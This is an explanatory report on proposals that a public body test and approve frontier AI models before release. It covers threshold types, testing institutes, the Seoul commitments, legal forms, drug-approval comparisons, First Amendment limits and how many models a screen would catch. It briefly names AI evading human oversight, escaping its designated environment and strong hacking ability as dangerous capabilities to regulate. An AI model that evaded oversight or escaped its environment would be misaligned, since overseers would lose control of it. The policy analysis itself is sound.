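# Capability-triggered approval of frontier AI models before release

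## What capability-triggered approval is

Capability-triggered approval is a form of AI regulation in which a developer may not release certain AI models until a public body has tested them and agreed to the release. The developer must seek that agreement once a model reaches a defined level of ability at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The closest real example is the nominally voluntary review that the US government ran in 2026 under Executive Order 14409. Most other versions are proposals, which borrow heavily from rules that AI companies wrote for themselves.

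In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law in its country requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit it to a public testing body before release. This screening threshold spares the testers from examining every model; exceeding it does not in itself make a model dangerous. The testers switch off the filters that normally make the model refuse, give it hacking tools and a few days of running time, and set it against a simulated company network with working defences. It breaks in on six attempts out of ten. The law sets the capability threshold at five out of ten, so the company needs the public body's approval to release the model. If the model had succeeded only twice, the company could have released it without approval.

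The public body then assesses how well the company can prevent misuse of this ability. For example, it checks how well the company's filters catch hacking requests and how hard it would be to steal the model. It can allow the release, allow it with conditions (such as limiting access to vetted security firms for the first three months), or hold the model back until the company fixes the weak points. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal in this area, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a similar range of outcomes, from unrestricted deployment to no deployment. They expected that deployment with added safeguards might often be the right answer.

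A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that an earlier official definition referred to "today's most advanced models", and that deleting "today's" lets the frontier shift as models improve. Anderljung and colleagues had used the term more narrowly, for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under the shifting definition a frontier model may be harmless, so regulators need another way to identify the dangerous ones, and in capability-triggered approval they use the capability threshold.

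Release means making a model available outside its developer, whether through a product, through a programming interface that other firms' software can call, or by publishing its trained parameters, known as weights. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model it has not released, and a rule that applies only to release does not cover it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that before launch, developers use models in-house and try them out on crowdworkers, and thieves can steal them. As an example of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model, they cited LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

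The network exercise in the invented case is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do at a given task. Safeguards are measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a capable model and keep the model itself from acting harmfully. For example, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers that screen users' messages and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The release decision is separate from the evaluation because a model's raw ability can put it over the threshold while good safeguards still make its release acceptable.

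### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Three quantities can serve as the trigger for a duty, and they sit at different distances from the harm that people worry about.

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better data and methods can make a model more capable without more compute, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety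 Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and should never decide whether a model is released.

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at a dangerous task. One threshold in OpenAI's policy is met when a model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. That help is judged against the tools available in 2021. Testers can check for such an ability far more directly than they can estimate the chance of an attack, and it is much more closely tied to harm than the number of operations used to train the model. The threshold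 doesn't account for how many people want to do harm, what else they would need, or how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm itself. US aviation regulators, for example, say the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues sketch an AI version that would limit how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are set in terms of the harm society cares about, in units that allow cyber and biological risks to be compared. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, because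 frontier AI has neither the decades of data that aviation has nor failure modes that engineers understand.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. The regulator first sets a tolerable level of risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to work out what level of ability would push the risk past the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

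Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government will accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that some group carries out a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts believe that 20 groups try each year, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The starting risk is then about one in 5,000. A model that makes each group five times as likely to succeed would raise the risk to the limit, so the capability threshold should be set at that level of help. But if 100 groups actually try, the starting risk is already about one in 1,000, and any help from a model would exceed the limit. The weakness of this method is that the threshold depends on a guess about the number of groups, which has nothing to do with the model.

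This sensitivity supports Koessler and colleagues' caution that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that a hard limit on estimated risk gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. But ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, and in their reading, companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm without asking how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, since most of the people who bear it are not the company's customers or shareholders.

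### The testing institutes

Several governments already have public bodies that test advanced AI models and could run the tests. This report calls them AI safety institutes, whatever their current names. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States announced an AI Safety Institute the same month as Britain and housed it in NIST, the standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

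Both began as testers without power to stop a release. Developers gave them access by agreement, and nobody was obliged to act on a worrying result. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers gave such institutes the job of sharing best practices and evaluation datasets and working together on guidelines for safety testing, but did not mention approval of models.

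### From the 2023 proposals to Seoul

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published a proposal that set out the case for public approval in a recognisable form. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of finished products would be inadequate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, leaks, publication or imitation.

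Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The strictest version would require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as companies may sell drugs only after proper testing. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also admitted that nobody knew which models were "sufficiently dangerous", and that their own definition was too imprecise for regulatory use.

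Companies made the first serious attempts to draw that line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a policy tied to capabilities in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, for example in biology that could assist weapons development, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Approval regimes would later borrow this trigger, but under these policies each company set its own threshold, ran its own test and gave itself permission.

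At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments tried to turn this practice into a general promise. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies signed on the first day, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Their home governments were to have input on the thresholds "as appropriate".

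The next day, 27 countries and the European Union made a matching promise to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds of severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it. Their examples were helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own statement is weaker, with a plan to identify thresholds and "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

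### What became of the Seoul promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). More than half of the published or announced frameworks dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline probably prompted some of them. All three Chinese signatories were among the other eight, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. IBM and Samsung were also among the eight, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tracking page, lists a summary of IBM's existing governance practices and a Samsung framework for AI that runs on devices.

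METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 companies' frameworks, and conditions for halting deployment also in nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice, and the scores cover only what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity explains only part of the low scores.

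In February 2026 Anthropic, which had started the practice, loosened its own version by dropping the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable from the third edition of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the company's main reason is that if one developer stops and the others do not, the careful one falls behind and the risk remains. They add that the old promise always had an escape clause, and that existing protections stayed in place. Anthropic also reported that its preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out.

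The first reason supports public approval, since a rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for going first. Williams and Freund also say that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold that brought burdensome requirements. This supports public approval too, because an outside tester would not share that incentive. The difficulty of measurement counts against it, because any public body that took over the thresholds would face the same difficulty.

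The governments' promise produced less, and the French summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds. Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had urged countries to adopt rough interim thresholds and refine them later. Its paper *AI risk thresholds* suggested starting from capabilities that companies already watched for, such as self-replication and help with biological synthesis, combined with a limit on training compute.

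Some of the Seoul language did become law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In both cases the developer still sets the thresholds and can release a model without a public body's consent.

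On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all Seoul signatories, signed an accord with the White House on AI safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord is based on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026), published the day after the signing, reports that it keeps the United States relying on self-regulation.

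## How approval of a release differs from licensing

Under the Seoul promises and the White House accord, each company still decides when to release a model. A legislature that wants a public body to have a say in that decision can write the law in at least five ways. People often call all of them "licensing", but they apply to different things at different times, and the differences matter most when the regulator is slow or short of staff.

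### Five legal forms

A developer licence gives a company standing permission for an activity, such as training models above a certain size. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that he also wanted each model to pass specific tests before deployment, so his plan combined licensing with approval before release.

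A model licence covers one model, and the process can start before that model exists. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) bases a detailed version on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company planning a very large training run would first need the regulator's authorisation to train. During training, the company and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. If the finished model met the requirements, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions of lawful use.

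Capability-triggered approval, by contrast, leaves training alone and applies only to a finished model.

Under a notice-and-wait rule, a company tells the regulator what it plans to release and can go ahead after a fixed number of days unless the regulator objects. US drug law worked this way from 1938 to 1962. A company's application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

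A regulator with the power to stop a release can order a company to hold back or withdraw a model, but the company does not need permission beforehand. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed combining this power with compulsory testing, writing that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards.

| Form | What the law regulates | What starts the duty | If the regulator does nothing | Who bears the burden of proof | Later change to the model |
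|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | A company's activity | A plan to do the licensed activity | The company may not start | The company, to get the licence; usually the regulator, to revoke it | No new step if the licence covers it |
| Model licence | One model, often from before training | A plan to train that model | The company may not train or release it | The company | An amended or new licence |
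| Capability-triggered approval | The release of one model | A test result at or above the capability threshold | Release stays unlawful, unless the statute sets a deadline | The tester, on capability; then the company, on safeguards | A new test if the change could raise capability or weaken safeguards |
| Notice and waiting period | The timing of a release | A plan to release | The company may release when the period ends | The regulator, to justify an objection | A new notice if the change is large enough |
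| Power to stop a release | A release the regulator judges dangerous | The regulator's order | The company may release and carry on | The regulator | No new step unless the regulator issues an order |

A legislature can combine these basic versions. If it adds a deadline to capability-triggered approval and treats the regulator's silence as consent, the result is a notice-and-wait rule that applies only to dangerous models. An understaffed regulator would then let strong models through whenever it missed the deadline, whereas without a deadline it would hold them back until it could review them, perhaps for months, without giving a reason.

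### A large weak model and a small strong one

Two invented models illustrate how much depends on the choice of form. The thresholds are the same as in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations for compute and five break-ins out of ten attempts for capability. A large company trains Heron with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, mostly to translate and summarise documents, and Heron breaks into the testers' simulated network once in 20 attempts. A ten-person firm trains Wren with 6 × 10²⁴ operations on a well-chosen collection of software flaws, and Wren breaks in eight times out of ten.

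A developer licence tied to compute would apply to Heron's maker but miss Wren's. Even if a licensed company had built Wren, nobody would necessarily examine the model itself. A model licence has a similar problem, since Heron would go through the whole certification process for little benefit while Wren would skip it. Salvador lists this weakness of compute as a filter among five major challenges for such a scheme. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would also leave out a ten-person firm.

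Capability-triggered approval handles Heron well. The testers find that Heron, though large, falls below the capability threshold, so the company can release it without approval. Wren is small but dangerous enough to need approval, but the testers never examine it because it used too little compute to meet the screening rule. The legislature could require approval for any model that crosses the capability threshold, whatever its size. The small firm would then have to test Wren itself or risk unknowingly breaking the law.

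If every developer had to give 30 days' notice, both models would wait. Wren would go out on day 31 unless someone at the regulator singled it out from the other notices. If the regulator instead had only the power to stop releases, both would go out on the first day. The regulator could order Wren's maker to shut it down once it had evidence of attacks, provided the model ran on the maker's own servers. If the maker had published the weights, the order would achieve very little, because nobody can recall the copies.

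### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed a licensing system that covers far more than release. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

A company would need a training licence to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. To get it, the company would submit plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable danger. Cloud providers and data centres that can run more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A facility at that limit would take just over three years to run 10²⁵ operations, so this licence would cover sites too small to train such a model quickly. Developers who build on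 a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if they had not significantly upgraded the model's capabilities.

The application licence is the part closest to capability-triggered approval, because a real review happens only when a change makes the model more capable. But someone must decide what counts as a significant upgrade, and the developer who made the change has a reason to call it minor.

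ControlAI would also prohibit developers, even below the compute thresholds, from building systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Developers would also need a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. The regulator could respond to breaches by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and seeking criminal penalties. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* adds hacking to the forbidden capabilities and would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use any of them.

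Under this scheme, Heron's maker would need a licence before training began. Wren's maker would not, because Wren was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but the ban on hacking could still make the model unlawful. The prohibitions can therefore apply to models below the compute threshold, and they are very broad. Read literally, the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would cover a coding assistant that an AI company uses in its own research.

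ControlAI's licensing proposal is broad because the group wants to prevent superintelligence from being built at all. A rule about release can't do that, because a company could still train any model and use it in-house. Someone mainly worried about criminals using a public model to hack hospitals has much less reason to require licenses for training.

### What drug approval can teach

Supporters and opponents of a gate both compare it to drug approval. The comparison works best on incentives. AI Now points out that a drug company can't market a drug to doctors until the FDA approves it, so the company has to comply to earn anything from the drug. AI companies usually face fines after the fact, which the largest can treat as a routine expense. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA has less power to act and is less often successful when it does.

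Approval also places the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA system requires developers to demonstrate that a product is safe and effective at a series of "approval gates". AI Now adds that this produced knowledge as well as safety, because companies had to pay for research into how drugs work in order to enter the market, and much of that knowledge then became public. AI is now poorly understood, as drugs were, and an approval gate could give developers a similar reason to find out what their models can do.

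The comparison with drug approval is weaker for the products themselves. A drug has a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and a trial can check whether it works. General-purpose models have no single use, and AI Now doubts that anyone can identify all their possible harms in advance. It thinks drug-style review suits finished applications much better than the underlying models. Capability-triggered approval avoids part of this difficulty because testers look for a few named abilities and leave the rest to other laws. Unlike FDA review, it does not weigh a product's benefits against its harms.

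A drug is also a fixed object, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. It is fairly clear when a company starts marketing a drug, but much less so when an AI model enters the market, because a company might use the model internally, share it with a few partners or build it into an existing service.

Requiring approval before a release may not prevent harm from earlier distribution, as drug regulators found with thalidomide. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell the drug as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by refusing to approve it because the evidence was thin. Under the rule at the time, the application would have taken effect after 60 days if the agency had done nothing. Congress changed the rule in 1962 to require an affirmative decision from the agency. But the firm had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients without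 the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. A rule about AI releases would have the same gap if companies could give unapproved models to large groups of early users.

### The arguments for a mandatory gate

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They cited incidents involving AI agents that summer and several whistleblowers. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. Their main argument was that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

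The letter did not ask for a public body to approve each release. The further argument for requiring approval, beyond binding standards, is that some harm can't be undone, so it makes sense to check for it before release. A fine may deter a company from selling a faulty service, but it can't retrieve published weights or reverse an attack on a power grid.

A law can make audits compulsory without letting anyone block a release. OpenAI proposed something like this in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not stop a deployment, whereas Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse one. The difference matters when a company fails its audit and wants to release anyway. If the audit has been published, customers, insurers and courts may punish the company. That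 could be enough for a model that gives bad legal advice, but it's harder to see how it would be enough for one that helps a small group make a pathogen.

Anthropic previously backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Amodei no longer thinks such laws are enough, citing his company's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. He wants qualified third parties to test models for cyber risks, biological risks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Many of Anthropic's competitors could not afford to meet this requirement, though Anthropic could.

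### The arguments against

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that a government can use it to get other things it wants. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that once release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". His example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which would have looked very different if officials could have held up all of the company's releases. The EFF, a digital rights group, told a court that the Pentagon's real motive was to punish an uncooperative company, not to protect security.

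*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how registration became licensing in China. In 2022 the authorities began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 they extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. Loesel fears that an American approval condition about cyberweapons could similarly expand to cover opinions.

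Supporters can answer that a good statute would limit the regulator to a few named capabilities, make it give reasons and let companies appeal. They can add that governments can gain leverage without a statute, since critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), say the voluntary US system of 2026 already amounts to licensing. This is a good argument for writing the limits into law, but they might still work poorly in practice, because a company that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its lead.

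An approval requirement may also protect established companies from competition. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the US review lets leading firms present themselves as "trusted partners" of the government and keep competitors out, and that making the review mandatory would only entrench this. The FDA's history partly supports this worry. AI Now cites an estimate that companies' fees paid for 65% of the agency's work in 2022, under terms that the agency negotiates with the industry. A capability threshold reduces the problem, since most small developers would never reach it. But a firm like Wren's would reach it, and would find the delay and legal costs much harder to bear than Google would.

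Castro also warns about delay. Developers work in cycles of months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The FAA's timeline is weak evidence of how long a review limited to a handful of abilities would take, and a statute could set a deadline of weeks. Still, each week of review keeps a useful tool from the people who defend networks, unless the regulator allows them early access.

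His point about foreign competitors is harder to answer. American firms would bear the costs, while anyone could download a similar open-weight model from abroad. A gate can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, just as the FDA can have drugs stopped at the border, but downloads face no border check. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see a benefit in holding back a strong model, because this also keeps its technology from rival states. Against open-weight models, a gate only gives defenders time to fix their systems. They get a year if a free foreign model is a year behind, but almost no time if it is two weeks behind.

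Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a different criticism in comments on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. She said that many of the most worrying risks come from the way companies use models internally, and that a barrier to release would do nothing about those risks and would lengthen the time in which outside experts can't examine the models. Salvador's answer is to regulate from early development onwards. That would cover internal use, but it would bring back the drawbacks of licensing training, including for models like Heron.

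Many opponents of a gate still want the government to test models. Castro would give CAISI more money and keep its work with companies cooperative. Loesel supports a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier in which developers agree to give CAISI access to models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. This resembles a notice-and-wait rule without the power to object, and it would need no new law. It could help a great deal when a company and the government both want to fix a problem, but it gives the government no way to compel a company that refuses.

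### What US law would allow

In the United States, mandatory approval of AI models before release would need an act of Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval of AI models would count as such a question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher point out that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them.

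The most likely substitute is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on large models. The Act lets a president put government orders first and collect information from industry. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, and that it is therefore a poor basis for stopping a company from releasing software. President Trump's June 2026 order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

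An act of Congress would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone speaks. Whether requiring approval before an AI model's release is a prior restraint depends first on whether a model is speech, which the Supreme Court had not settled when Mark and Scher wrote.

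Mark and Scher think courts would treat different parts of a model differently. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program, and the courts treated code that people read and discuss as speech. The appeal court distinguished it from code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher put a model's weights in the second group, because people don't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model as a form of the users' own speech.

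Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails. If he is right, a regulator that demands stronger guardrails before a release is interfering with expression.

Mark and Scher assume that courts will find some protection, and describe a lawful gate as an administrative prior restraint, the category that covers permits and licences. Courts accept these if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The last condition conflicts with the drug model, in which the company has to prove its product safe. The promptness condition also prevents the regulator from delaying a decision indefinitely. A US statute that met these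 conditions would therefore look more like a notice-and-wait rule than like drug approval.

The government could avoid the procedural conditions if a court saw the rule as neutral about content. It would then need to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest, and courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important. If the court did not see the rule as neutral, the rule would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. Mark and Scher think a gate could pass it, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons on similar grounds, and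 to be more sceptical about loss of control.

A cyber threshold may be easier to defend in court than a biological one, even if the biological risk is worse, because the tests differ. A cyber test can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and a court could easily see a limit on that ability as a limit on conduct. A biology test often checks whether the model will write out certain instructions, and a limit on that looks much more like a restriction on speech.

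Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that disclosure laws can also violate the First Amendment by making companies publish information, with California as an early test case.

Even a valid statute could leave the regulator too slow. If the agency set its thresholds through ordinary rulemaking, Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a final review. That is up to eight months, not counting drafting. Approval to collect the necessary information from companies can take another 208 days. Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps, and Mark and Scher urge it to do so. But the steps also let outsiders object before a rule takes effect, so an exemption would strengthen the worry about political leverage.

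## Deciding which models must be tested

Whatever legal form a legislature picks, the regulator must choose which models to test. It can use the screening threshold to make a first selection with little effort. It can't use the capability threshold for this, because nobody knows whether a model exceeds that threshold until someone has tested it. The regulator also can't test every model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has more than 3,700 models in its database, and testing one properly for hacking ability takes skilled staff and days of computer time.

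### A cheap screen, then a real test

In a two-stage regime, a model would go through these steps:

1. Before training starts, the developer works out whether the model will meet the screening threshold. If it will, the developer tells the regulator, which can reserve testers and computers for the month when training should end.
2. When training ends, the developer gives the testers access, including to a version without its usual filters, and they run the capability evaluation.
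3. If the result is below the capability threshold, the developer may release the model, having lost only some time. Otherwise the regulator goes on to examine the safeguards and decide on approval.

The screen can err by selecting a harmless model, like Heron, the large weak model in the earlier example, or by missing a dangerous one, like Wren, the small hacking model. Testing Heron wastes some staff time, but if the screen misses Wren, no later step catches it before release. This is a reason to set the screen's threshold low and accept that most of the tested models will turn out to be harmless. In 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, below the frontier, as the most cautious choice, but warned that it might create unnecessary burdens. How low the regulator can set the threshold depends on how many models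 its testers can handle.

### How many models each line would catch

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that by April 2025, two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about 30 with more than 10²⁵. The next month, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above 10²³. Lowering the threshold for testing from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore have meant testing about 15 times as many models, and lowering it further to 10²³ would have multiplied that number by about ten.

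These numbers will grow quickly. Epoch AI projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time, then used past patterns to estimate how many smaller models would accompany it. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the median rises to 235, with a range of 61 to 528. The median forecast therefore implies an average of nearly 70 new models a year between those dates, or more than one a week.

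Kumar and Manning started instead from the total computation used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both rely on Epoch's records of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data. Those records also leave out many smaller models, so the true counts above the lower thresholds are probably higher.

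The forecasts also count training runs, while an approval regime would have to deal with releases. For example, Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that wanted to test both would need two testing slots.

One way to keep the workload steady is to define the screen relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of that run, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. A small testing body could probably handle that many. But a developer would need to know what its rivals had trained to be sure whether the rule covered its model. A model could also fall outside the screen because someone else had built a much bigger one, even though the model itself was no less dangerous.

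### What the screen could measure

Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it should consider whether developers can tell early if a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). No available measure does well on all three criteria.

Training compute does well on the first two. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate it before the main training run, and can use either of two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The second method, for large language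 models of a common type, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this method, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer and the chip owner can check these figures against their records, but outsiders often can't. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Around mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it believed were below but could not rule out.

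A developer can avoid a compute threshold by keeping its training run just below it. The Commission also allows compute estimates to be off by 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith for a run that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. That margin matters little if the threshold is only a rough filter, but it would matter a great deal if the threshold decided who may release a model.

Revenue and spending are easier for outsiders to verify, since auditors and tax authorities already check them. A company also knows its figures well before it releases a model. It could split itself up to stay under the limit, which is why SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliated companies. The bigger weakness is that neither figure measures anything about the model itself. The ten-person company that makes Wren would fall below any revenue threshold a legislature is likely to adopt.

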